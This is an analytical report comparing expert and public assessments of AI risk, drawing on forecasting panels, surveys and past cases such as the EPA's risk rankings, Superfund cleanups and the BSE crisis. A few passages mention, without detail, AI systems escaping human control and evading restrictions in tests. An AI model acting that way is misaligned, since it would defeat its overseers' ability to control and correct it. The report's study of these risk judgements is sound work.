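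Experts on the Delphi panel rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. That makes each estimate better informed, but it means different people judged different risks. For example, 163 experts judged the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 judged environmental harm, which tied for first place under pragmatic mitigations. Having different raters could distort the ranking if, for example, specialists in AI's environmental effects exaggerate the dangers in their field more than privacy specialists do in theirs.

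All the experts answered one question about the full list, choosing up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). So nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose even the most common answer. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity.

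Experts rank AI risks differently by concern than by assessed risk, much as Friedman's respondents worried about terrorism more than its death toll would suggest. Saeri and colleagues think the experts may have reacted to prominent risks outside their own field, or cared about harms that the severity scale left out. A politician who cites "what experts worry about most" could mean either ranking.

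### Specialists beside trained forecasters

Superforecasters offer a different kind of expertise, since they have a record of accurate prediction but usually no special knowledge of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which superforecasters, AI specialists and the general public answer the same questions. In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%.

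The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when not asked to assume a particular speed of AI progress. These estimates are far lower than the Delphi study's 21.5%, but they are for a far larger event. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, hundreds of times the Delphi threshold.

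The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion allows a closer comparison. The median expert thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by then. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher and their threshold for money was the same. This may be partly because they could also count intangible harms. The studies also summarise answers differently. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the median is 5%, but the mean, which Saeri and colleagues report, is 20%. The Delphi panel may also have been more worried.

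How risks are grouped also affects what the results show. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The Delphi study combined cyberattacks and weapons into a single risk, so that risk's high score doesn't show which concerned the experts more.

Researchers have scored some earlier forecasts. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters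 2.3%. Across four such AI results, specialists had given an average chance of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and they were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

AI progress has continued to surprise forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Forecasters also expected too much on one benchmark in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

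Errors in predicting the speed of AI progress lead to errors in estimating risk. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2030 was about 12 times more likely with rapid progress than with slow progress. If experts keep underestimating how fast AI improves, their overall risk estimates are probably too low, assuming they are right about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

Accuracy in short-term forecasting does not show whom to believe about that danger. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risks. In another exercise, 22 people tried to find out why they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

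### Whether experts judge risk better than lay people

The usual case for following experts assumes that they judge risks more accurately than other people. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts were more accurate, or even that they judged risks differently. The early research had weak methods, and in later studies the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic ways known to affect judgements of risk.

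Gender, for example, can make experts seem less worried than lay people even if their training has no effect. This happens when most of the experts in a study are men, half the lay people are women, and men tend to give lower risk ratings whatever their job. Any comparison between the public and the Delphi panel, which was 68% male, could have the same problem.

Evidence on accuracy was especially scarce. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had compared expert and lay estimates with true death rates. In that study, by Slovic and colleagues, 15 experts from mixed backgrounds came closer to the true figures than lay people did. The better-known finding, that experts' risk ratings follow annual deaths, shows more about what experts mean by "risk" than about how accurately they estimate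 it.

A lack of good studies does not mean that experts and lay people are equally accurate, and the 2022 tournament has since provided a stronger test. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which is as large as the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. But individual specialists and superforecasters did no better than a formula that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to trust a panel over a single famous expert. However, the questions covered topics such as the cost of hydrogen and scores on AI tests, and experts could forecast those well but still be poor at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

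### What later events can settle

Expert rankings deserve the most trust for risks such as fraud, where experts have records to work from and soon find out when they are wrong. For loss of control, experts still know more than the public about what AI systems can do and how well existing safeguards work, but they lack past cases from which to estimate how often a dangerous ability leads to disaster.

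Waiting will provide little of that evidence. Suppose an official considers two panels equally credible, and one puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 20% while the other puts it at 0.3%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the official should raise their confidence in the second panel from 50% to only about 55%, because both panels thought that outcome was likely. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the first panel, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

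Some long-range questions have no independent outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's answer as 2050, if it happens this century. A later vote by the panel would decide whether that forecast was right.

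Predictions about smaller events can test experts' judgment sooner than predictions about catastrophes. Experts who expect AI to disrupt critical infrastructure can predict how many serious failures will occur each year, and those who fear loss of control can predict how often AI systems will evade restrictions in tests. If experts are repeatedly wrong, that would be a reason to doubt that they understand how the harm comes about. A record of accurate predictions would make their ranking of larger risks more credible, though it wouldn't show how often a small failure grows into a catastrophe.

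## Direct comparisons of public and expert views on AI

Public polls and expert panels usually ask different questions, so a gap between their results may come from the wording. A few researchers have asked both groups the same questions about AI. The groups can differ in how worried they are overall or in which risks worry them most.

Suppose the public rates its worry about fraud at 80 out of 100, job losses at 70 and biased hiring at 60, while experts rate theirs at 50, 40 and 30. The experts are much less worried, but the two rankings are identical. If the experts' ratings were 60, 70 and 80, the groups would be equally worried on average but rank the risks in opposite orders. A department that already has an AI budget mainly needs to know the order, while the level of worry matters more to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on AI compared with hospitals.

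### Seven concerns in the United States

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. Of the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Both groups also rated seven specific concerns. The table gives the share who were extremely or very concerned about each, with each group's ranking in brackets.

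| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% (1) | 65% (2) |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% (2) | 59% (3) |
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% (3) | 70% (1) |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% (4) | 52% (5) |
| Less connection between people | 57% (5) | 37% (6) |
| Job loss | 56% (6) | 25% (7) |
| Biased decisions | 55% (7) | 55% (4) |

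The average is 63% for the public and 52% for the experts. The two groups' rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

Job loss had the largest gap between the public and experts in the share who were highly concerned, at 31 points, yet it ranked near the bottom for both groups. The same share of each group was highly concerned about bias, but it ranked last for the public and fourth for experts. Someone comparing these shares could conclude that the public and experts disagree about jobs and agree about bias, while someone comparing the rankings could conclude the opposite.

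The public's last four concerns, including job loss, are within three points of one another, so their order means little. The experts were clearly less worried about job loss than about bias, which scored 30 points higher.

Gender explains little of the difference in concern between the public and the experts. Among men, 46% of the public and 11% of the experts were more concerned than excited. Among women, the figures were 55% and 24%. Differences in income or education could still account for part of the gap.

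Although the experts expected more benefit from AI than the public did, the two groups had similar concerns about regulation. When asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts chose not far enough.

The seven concerns did not include extinction or loss of control. On the closest question, 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Respondents had to decide whether "major harm" meant fatal car crashes or the end of humanity. In an interview about Pew's AI surveys with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the interviewee said that the questions stay broad and avoid jargon. Everyone can answer such questions, but the answers don't show where either group would rank loss of control.

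### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer list, which did include those dangers. It compared a sample of 1,100 Germans with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The ratings covered likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100.

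The public's average risk rating was 34.7 and the experts' was 19.3, both on the risky side of the midpoint. Neighbouring points on the scale are 40 apart, so the difference of 15.4 is less than half a step.

The two groups also ranked the scenarios similarly. Their average risk ratings in the paper's full table correlate at about 0.80 across the 71 scenarios, and their expectations of what will happen correlate at 0.73. The experts saw more risk than the public in 17 scenarios. The next table shows the five scenarios for which the public's risk rating most exceeded the experts', and the two with the largest gaps in the other direction.

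| In ten years, AI… | Public | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps us to have better relationships | 33 | −31 | +64 |
| explains its decisions | 11 | −51 | +62 |
| creates many jobs | 29 | −21 | +50 |
| flies planes autonomously | 37 | −13 | +50 |
| drives cars independently | 36 | −11 | +47 |
| writes news independently | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 38 | 62 | −24 |

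The three largest gaps concern things that sound desirable, such as an AI system explaining its decisions. It is strange to call that risky, so the public may have been expressing a general distrust of AI. The correlations between risk and benefit ratings support this. People in the public sample who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit (−0.64), and the link was much weaker among experts (−0.30). The affect heuristic would produce this pattern if it were stronger in the public.

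The gap is smaller for the thirteen statements that name a plain harm, such as AI destroying jobs, dividing society or being misused by criminals. The public's ratings for these statements average 41 and the experts' average 36. A different choice of statements would change these figures somewhat, but a good part of the overall gap in "risk" seems to be a disagreement about AI's benefits.

AI that humans can no longer control had the 8th-highest risk rating among the public, at 57, and the 18th-highest among experts, at 44. The public also rated AI that destroys humanity as a higher risk than experts did, at 42 compared with 31, but it ranked lower among the public, at 28th compared with 23rd. The expert ranks are rough because only about 25 experts judged each scenario. If their ratings varied as much as those in the whole expert sample, each expert average has a margin of error of around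 25 points.

Both the public and experts gave a higher risk rating to AI that "knows everything about me" than to AI that destroys humanity. They are unlikely to have thought surveillance would be worse for them, so they probably rated extinction lower because they did not expect it. Experts put its likelihood at −76 and the public at −20. A low risk rating can therefore mean that people consider an outcome unlikely, even if they think it would matter a great deal.

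Experts gave an average rating of −81, and the public −43, when asked how good or bad it would be if AI destroyed humanity. The paper's text describes the public as more negative, but its table of ratings shows the opposite. A score of −43 for the end of humanity suggests that many people chose middling answers without much thought, which would pull all the public's averages towards the middle. Brauner and colleagues interpret the wider spread of the experts' ratings as a more nuanced view of AI, but some of the difference may come from how carefully each group filled in the survey.

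The team also tested how much risk and benefit each contribute to a person's overall opinion of AI. Among the public, benefit had about twice the weight of risk (0.70 against 0.36), and among experts about three times (0.62 against 0.20). This analysis compared people, to see whether those who see more risk in AI generally think worse of it. The researchers also compared scenarios, to see whether riskier scenarios got worse overall ratings. In that analysis, risk had almost the same weight for the public (0.50) and the experts (0.48). The second analysis is more relevant to setting priorities, because that means choosing among risks, and it gives little reason to think that experts discount risk.

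Only 57 of the 119 academics called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the others said they were well informed or had basic knowledge. The survey is also old. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates it to early 2023, just after the first surge of news about chatbots.

### What AI researchers worry about most

The largest comparison comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers that 4,260 researchers in 92 countries gave in June and July 2024. Some of the questions came from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

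The researchers viewed AI much more favorably than the British public did. Nine percent of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

Yet when researchers and the public picked negative impacts from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Among researchers, 77%, 65% and 59% chose these, according to Tech Brew (2025). Fourth place went to reduced social interaction among researchers and to worse customer service among the public. The researchers were surveyed worldwide and the public in only one country, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers based in Britain and the rest.

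The team invited 99,516 people who had published papers in AI and related fields, and reports a response rate of 7.6%. That rate counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. People with strong feelings about AI's social effects may have been more willing to answer.

The survey's most quoted result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. The table shows the four most common categories, plus bias and five categories related to advanced AI or its control.

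| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk, and argue that policymakers should work on present concerns "rather than speculating on future potential risks". But they put fears that AI systems would not share human goals in a separate category, alignment and control, and fears that people would gradually lose power in another, disempowerment. Together, the three categories make up to 8.4% of answers, nearly as much as misinformation. Adding advanced AI and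 unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%, more than malicious use.

Combining related categories on only one side would be unfair, since malicious use and misuse are also closely related. Together with overuse and uncritical use, they account for nearly a quarter of answers. So 3.4% understates how many researchers worry most about losing control of AI, but even on the broadest count, almost nine in ten named something else.

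*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by team member Karanam, goes further by suggesting that researchers are not worried about extinction. Its subtitle is "Our survey suggests not". The same reasoning would imply that researchers don't care about bias, which 4.5% named as their main worry. Yet 55% of the experts in Pew's survey, which began weeks later, were extremely or very concerned about bias. More researchers named jobs than bias as their main worry, but bias ranked far above jobs when Pew's experts rated each concern separately. The samples differed, but asking for a single worry will always give low figures when researchers have dozens of different ones.

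### How 3.4% fits with a high chance of catastrophe

The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave an average probability of 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities over five years. In a separate survey, 3.4% of researchers named existential risk. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the survey figure is a share of people rather than a probability.

The number of people who name a risk as their main worry is a poor guide to how probable the group thinks it is. Suppose each of 100 researchers thinks AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe but worries most about misinformation, which they see every day. Nobody names catastrophe as their main worry. Now suppose instead that three researchers are certain of a catastrophe and name it, while the other 97 rule it out. The share naming catastrophe rises from zero to 3%, but the group's average estimate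 of its probability falls from 15% to 3%.

The Delphi panel's "catastrophe" also covered much more than extinction, and the panel thought even false information could cause one. A researcher who named misinformation as their main worry could agree with all of the panel's estimates, and so could one who named malicious use because they feared terrorists would use AI to start an epidemic.

The two studies also recruited different kinds of experts. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk and governance, while O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had recently posted a paper in AI or a related field, including scientists who only apply AI in their own subject. The Delphi study also took place more than a year later, and AI improved a great deal in between. Nobody has asked the same experts both questions at the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much of the contrast comes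 from the task, the sample or the date.

Another survey of AI researchers suggests that the task respondents are given matters. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, and its title also describes their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts has asked researchers for forecasts since 2016, and O'Donovan and colleagues object to an earlier survey in the series because it asked for the probability of human extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The objection has some force, given how poorly specialists have forecast AI progress, but asking about a single worry also hides a lot.

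### Experts who are as worried as the public, or more so

Pew and Brauner both found experts less worried than the public overall, but the result depends on who the experts are and what they rate. In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), Bao, Calice and Brossard used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The table gives the results for 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample, as O'Donovan and colleagues summarise them.

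| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were positive about AI much more often than the public, but they were also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. If "sceptics" are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests, then 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), an earlier dissertation on researchers in the United States, also found that scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk but that scientists saw more benefit. Neither result concerns how the two groups rank particular risks.

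In another comparison, experts were more worried than the public. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked a representative sample of Americans and a worldwide group of technology experts whether AI's effects by 2040 would be more negative than positive. On the seven topics that appear in both groups' lists of main concerns, an average of 48% of the public and 59% of the experts expected a mostly negative effect.

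The two groups' rankings had little in common either. Both put privacy first and politics third, but the public ranked employment second and wealth inequality last of the seven, while the experts ranked those two the other way round. The rank correlation is zero, compared with 0.68 for Pew's seven items. The Center describes its expert canvass as non-scientific, so it is weak evidence about experts in general, but it shows how easily a different group of experts and a different list can reverse the usual finding.

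### Whose worry is right

None of these researchers checked the answers against what later happened, so a gap between the groups cannot show which of them is mistaken. Both could be right. Brauner and colleagues asked about risk "for yourself personally", and AI's threat to "my professional future" scored 15 among the public and −13 among the academics. A university researcher who works on AI may be right to see little danger to their career, while a translator may be right to see a lot. Pew found that 76% of experts but only 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them more than harm them. If experts are right about their own prospects, some of their lower concern may come from being better placed to benefit, rather than from knowing more about AI.

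Experts may also have reasons to play down the risks, since their careers depend on AI. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. The difference may arise because academics know less about what companies do, or because employees are reluctant to think badly of their own industry.

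Some of the disagreements are about predictions that can be checked later. In a Pew survey, 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, and employment figures can eventually show which group was closer. Those figures can't settle how much a lost trucking job should matter compared with a biased hiring decision, because two people who agree on how common each will be could still rank the harms differently.

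Agreement between experts and the public does not prove that they are right. Both groups read many of the same news stories, and both may put disinformation or privacy first because those topics have had years of coverage. Their judgements are only partly independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between fully independent judgements. The shared top three are also only the most popular items on a list that somebody else wrote.

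## Cases from other fields where public concern was followed or overridden

Surveys cannot show whether the public or experts judge AI risks better while the worst harms have yet to happen. Older fields provide some evidence because governments had to choose between public concern and expert advice decades ago. One well-documented case began in 1986, when Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked staff to compare the risks from the country's main environmental problems. He thought an agency with limited money might be wise to prioritize the greatest risks.

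### Two rankings of environmental problems

About 75 managers and specialists worked on the comparison for nine months. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes their method. They divided environmental problems into 31 areas that roughly matched the EPA's programmes. Four groups then ranked the areas separately for cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. They did not merge the four rankings, which would have meant deciding, for example, how many cancer cases are as bad as a ruined estuary.

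The staff ranked only the risk that remained with existing controls in place. They left out the cost of reducing each risk, whether people had accepted it voluntarily, and whether they found it familiar.

EPA staff often lacked data for their report *Unfinished Business* (1987). For toxic air pollutants, they had good information on about 30 chemicals, which together posed a moderately high health risk. Hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. If the EPA had studied the worst chemicals first, the rest would add little risk, but if not, the 30 could be a small part of the problem. The staff had to use their judgement, so the report records expert opinion more than measurement.

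Later that year, EPA (1987) printed the staff's ranking in its magazine beside a ranking from national polls by the Roper Organization. The table compares some of the entries.

| Problem | EPA staff | Public (rank of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High (1) |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low | High (3) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4) |
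| Chemicals at work | High for health | Medium (6) |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium (7) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11) |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low (15) |

The staff also ranked radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground and causes lung cancer, as a high health risk. In a US poll from March 1990, 17% of people called radon a very serious problem, compared with 66% for hazardous waste sites. However, Sunstein notes that in one comparison, the public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the EPA's experts had not ranked at all.

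Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, gave several explanations in the magazine for the gap. The public had less information, and some of the findings surprised even the experts. The two groups had also answered different questions, since the experts added up harm across the country and ignored most of the qualities that make a risk seem unfair or frightening. The staff knew how worried the public was about hazardous waste and had double-checked its ranking, but they left it unchanged because few people lived close enough to a site to be exposed.

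The poll answers suggest that the public partly understood this. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Most of those who called it serious therefore did not see it as a danger to themselves. They may have been thinking of families who lived near dumps, or of companies that had dumped waste and gone unpunished. Those are reasons for a government to act, but they do not imply that hazardous waste caused more cancer than radon.

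The public ranked global warming last, which is harder to defend as a difference in values. Allen thought the main reasons were that people had barely heard of it and could not easily imagine its effects. The EPA's experts recognized its importance years before most of the public did.

### Budgets that followed the polls

The staff found that the EPA's own priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's estimates of risk. The agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, and little into radon, indoor air pollution and global warming. Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, attributes much of this to Congress, which passed laws on the problems that alarmed voters and gave the EPA detailed tasks and deadlines. The agency could not excuse a missed deadline by saying it had been working on something more important.

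Morgenstern did not conclude that the budget was wrong. Water pollution from factories posed a fairly low risk partly because the EPA had spent years controlling it, and the risk could rise again if the agency stopped. This defence of the budget was weaker for hazardous waste, where current risks appeared low even though the government had not yet spent much on control. Morgenstern suspected that the first dollars spent on a large, neglected risk would achieve more than more dollars spent on a small one, but the staff had not studied what any measure would cost or achieve. The cancer group's report, EPA's *Comparative Risk Project*, warned readers not to treat its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation.

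Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a body of outside scientists and other specialists, to review the work. Its 39-member committee found that the list of 31 problems mixed pollutants with their sources and with the groups exposed to them. The list also omitted the loss of natural habitats, which the committee considered one of the four greatest ecological risks. The EPA staff had built their list around existing laws and programmes, so a problem that Congress had overlooked could be missing from the expert ranking too.

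The committee declined to rank all the health risks because data on exposure were so poor. It named four areas where the evidence of high risk was strongest: outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution (including radon) and drinking water. The overview report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), recommended that the agency target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". This recommendation is closer to a rule for setting priorities than a ranking of risks by size would be. The board also accepted that public concern reflects values such as justice, and said that science should not be the only basis for policy. It told the EPA to balance science and public concern but gave no rule for doing so.

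In *Aiming Before We Shoot*, Reilly (1990) called for a national debate about these priorities, and the EPA began to assess budget changes by how much risk they would reduce. But it could move no more than $1 million between programmes within one appropriation without formal approval, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991) by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The EPA meanwhile expected yearly costs related to Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, to rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion by 2000.

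The reports had more influence on how officials studied risk. Researchers began to develop ways for citizens to rank risks with expert help. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, analysed 39 completed rankings of health risks and found that differences in project design had a profound effect on the results. In 2000, the problems ranked highest in such projects still tended to receive the least EPA money. In 2017, the EPA's new head, Scott Pruitt, promised to put Superfund cleanups "at the center of the agency's core mission," Inside Climate News reports.

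In *Getting Our Priorities Straight* (2001), the legal scholar David Driesen disputes inferring priorities from budgets. He points out that the government pays for many Superfund cleanups, whereas under the Clean Air Act it mostly writes rules and companies pay to follow them. Society as a whole spent far more on clean air than on Superfund, so the EPA's budget made hazardous waste look like a higher national priority than it was. This is a good objection to using budgets to compare hazardous waste with outdoor air pollution, but it does less to explain the neglect of radon, which no federal law required homeowners to reduce.

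If Congress had followed the staff's ranking, the EPA would probably have spent more on radon and indoor air. The agency had no clear legal authority over the air in private homes, so the money would have gone first to research, testing and advice. The EPA later estimated that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, so a programme that prevented one in twenty would save about 1,000 lives a year. But such a programme relies on homeowners to test for radon and pay for repairs, and people who are not worried may do neither. Low public concern can therefore make spending less effective, even when experts have correctly judged the size of the risk.

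### What the waste cleanups bought

Congress created Superfund in 1980, after residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, discovered that their homes stood beside buried chemical waste. The law required the EPA to clean up the worst abandoned sites and make the responsible companies pay where possible. Kuran and Sunstein treat the public alarm over Love Canal as an availability cascade.

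The economists James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi examined planned cleanups at 150 sites in the 1990s. To estimate the total number of cancer cases, they combined the EPA's contamination data with data on how many people lived nearby, which the agency did not usually do. At most of the sites, they expected cleanup to avert less than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of over $100 million per case averted.

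Sites varied enormously around that average. Hamilton and Viscusi estimated that the most cost-effective 5% of the spending would achieve more than 99% of the reduction in cancer. Nearly all the benefit came from a few sites where many people might be exposed to dangerous chemicals. Much of the wasted spending therefore came from the government's choices about how thoroughly to clean up each site, which it made after deciding that hazardous waste was a priority.

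These figures would be too pessimistic if cleanups prevented other harms. Driesen makes this objection to cost-per-life figures in general, because they usually leave out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. Later evidence suggests the omission matters. The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti reported in 2011 that babies born to mothers who lived close to a Superfund site before its cleanup had a 20–25% higher risk of birth defects. Cleanups can also restore groundwater for future use. These benefits would lower the effective cost, but they seem unlikely to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a site with few people nearby.

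Driesen also objects that a high cost per life saved shows only that a rule may be too strict, not that the government tackled problems in the wrong order or that the money would otherwise have saved lives. Congressional Research Service (2004) quotes the economist Paul Portney, who argued that money spent on environmental protection "can't be spent on housing, or space, or health". That is true, but if a chemical company had saved money on a cleanup, the EPA could not have used that money to test homes for radon, and the company might have paid it to shareholders.

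Superfund officials did take account of risk. OTA, a research office that advised Congress, found that the EPA spent more at the more hazardous sites and saw no sign that the worst sites received lower priority. This is compatible with Hamilton and Viscusi's estimates, because an agency can spend most at the worst sites and still spend far too much at the others. As late as 1999, GAO's *Superfund* examined the agencies' efforts to direct limited cleanup money to the riskiest sites.

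In *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values*, Frank Cross, a professor of business regulation, argues that following public concern also harms disadvantaged people. He cites research by John Hird that found more Superfund sites in wealthier, better-educated communities, and reporting that sites in minority areas waited longer for cleanup. Another example is the replacement of DDT, a pesticide that persists in the environment, with chemicals that break down faster but are more poisonous to farmworkers. Cross blames public opinion for such results, but wealthier towns are more likely to gain an advantage when officials respond to lawyers, meetings and calls from politicians than when they follow a national poll, which counts everyone equally.

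If the government had instead concentrated on the worst sites and used cheap measures elsewhere, such as fences and clean water supplies, it would probably have prevented almost all the estimated cancers for much less money, and it could still have treated hazardous waste as an important problem. The public's ranking was a reason to start a cleanup programme, but it did not establish how clean the soil had to be.

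### British assurances about BSE

In November 1986, British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that newspapers called "mad cow disease". Nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. A committee of scientists judged the risk remote, but many consumers were worried enough to stop buying beef. The dispute was about a single danger and involved no competing rankings.

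The zoologist Richard Southwood chaired the committee, which reported in February 1989. It thought BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. The government had already banned feeding cattle and sheep remains to cattle in 1988, and in November 1989 it banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food.

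Ministers told the public there was nothing to fear. In May 1990, beef sales dropped after a pet cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might be able to infect other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the government's chief medical officer said beef was safe to eat.

On March 20, 1996, British ministers announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE (mad cow disease) was the most likely cause. The European Union banned exports of British beef, and the British government had millions of cattle destroyed. The new form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

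An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. Most of their measures were sensible, but some came late and officials enforced them poorly. The inquiry concluded that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction and that its "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". People felt betrayed when the 1996 announcement came.

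The reassurance also weakened the precautions. Officials had played down the importance of the ban on brains and spinal cords, so slaughterhouses and inspectors had less reason to take it seriously. In 1995, government vets found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed for human consumption.

Worried consumers had no better evidence than Southwood's committee, and many soon went back to eating beef. The committee had also stated what would follow if its judgement proved wrong. It would therefore be too simple to say that the public was right and the experts were wrong. Ministers took an uncertain estimate that the chance of infection was small and told the public that beef was safe, although even a small chance of infecting a whole population of beef eaters could be one of the country's largest food risks.

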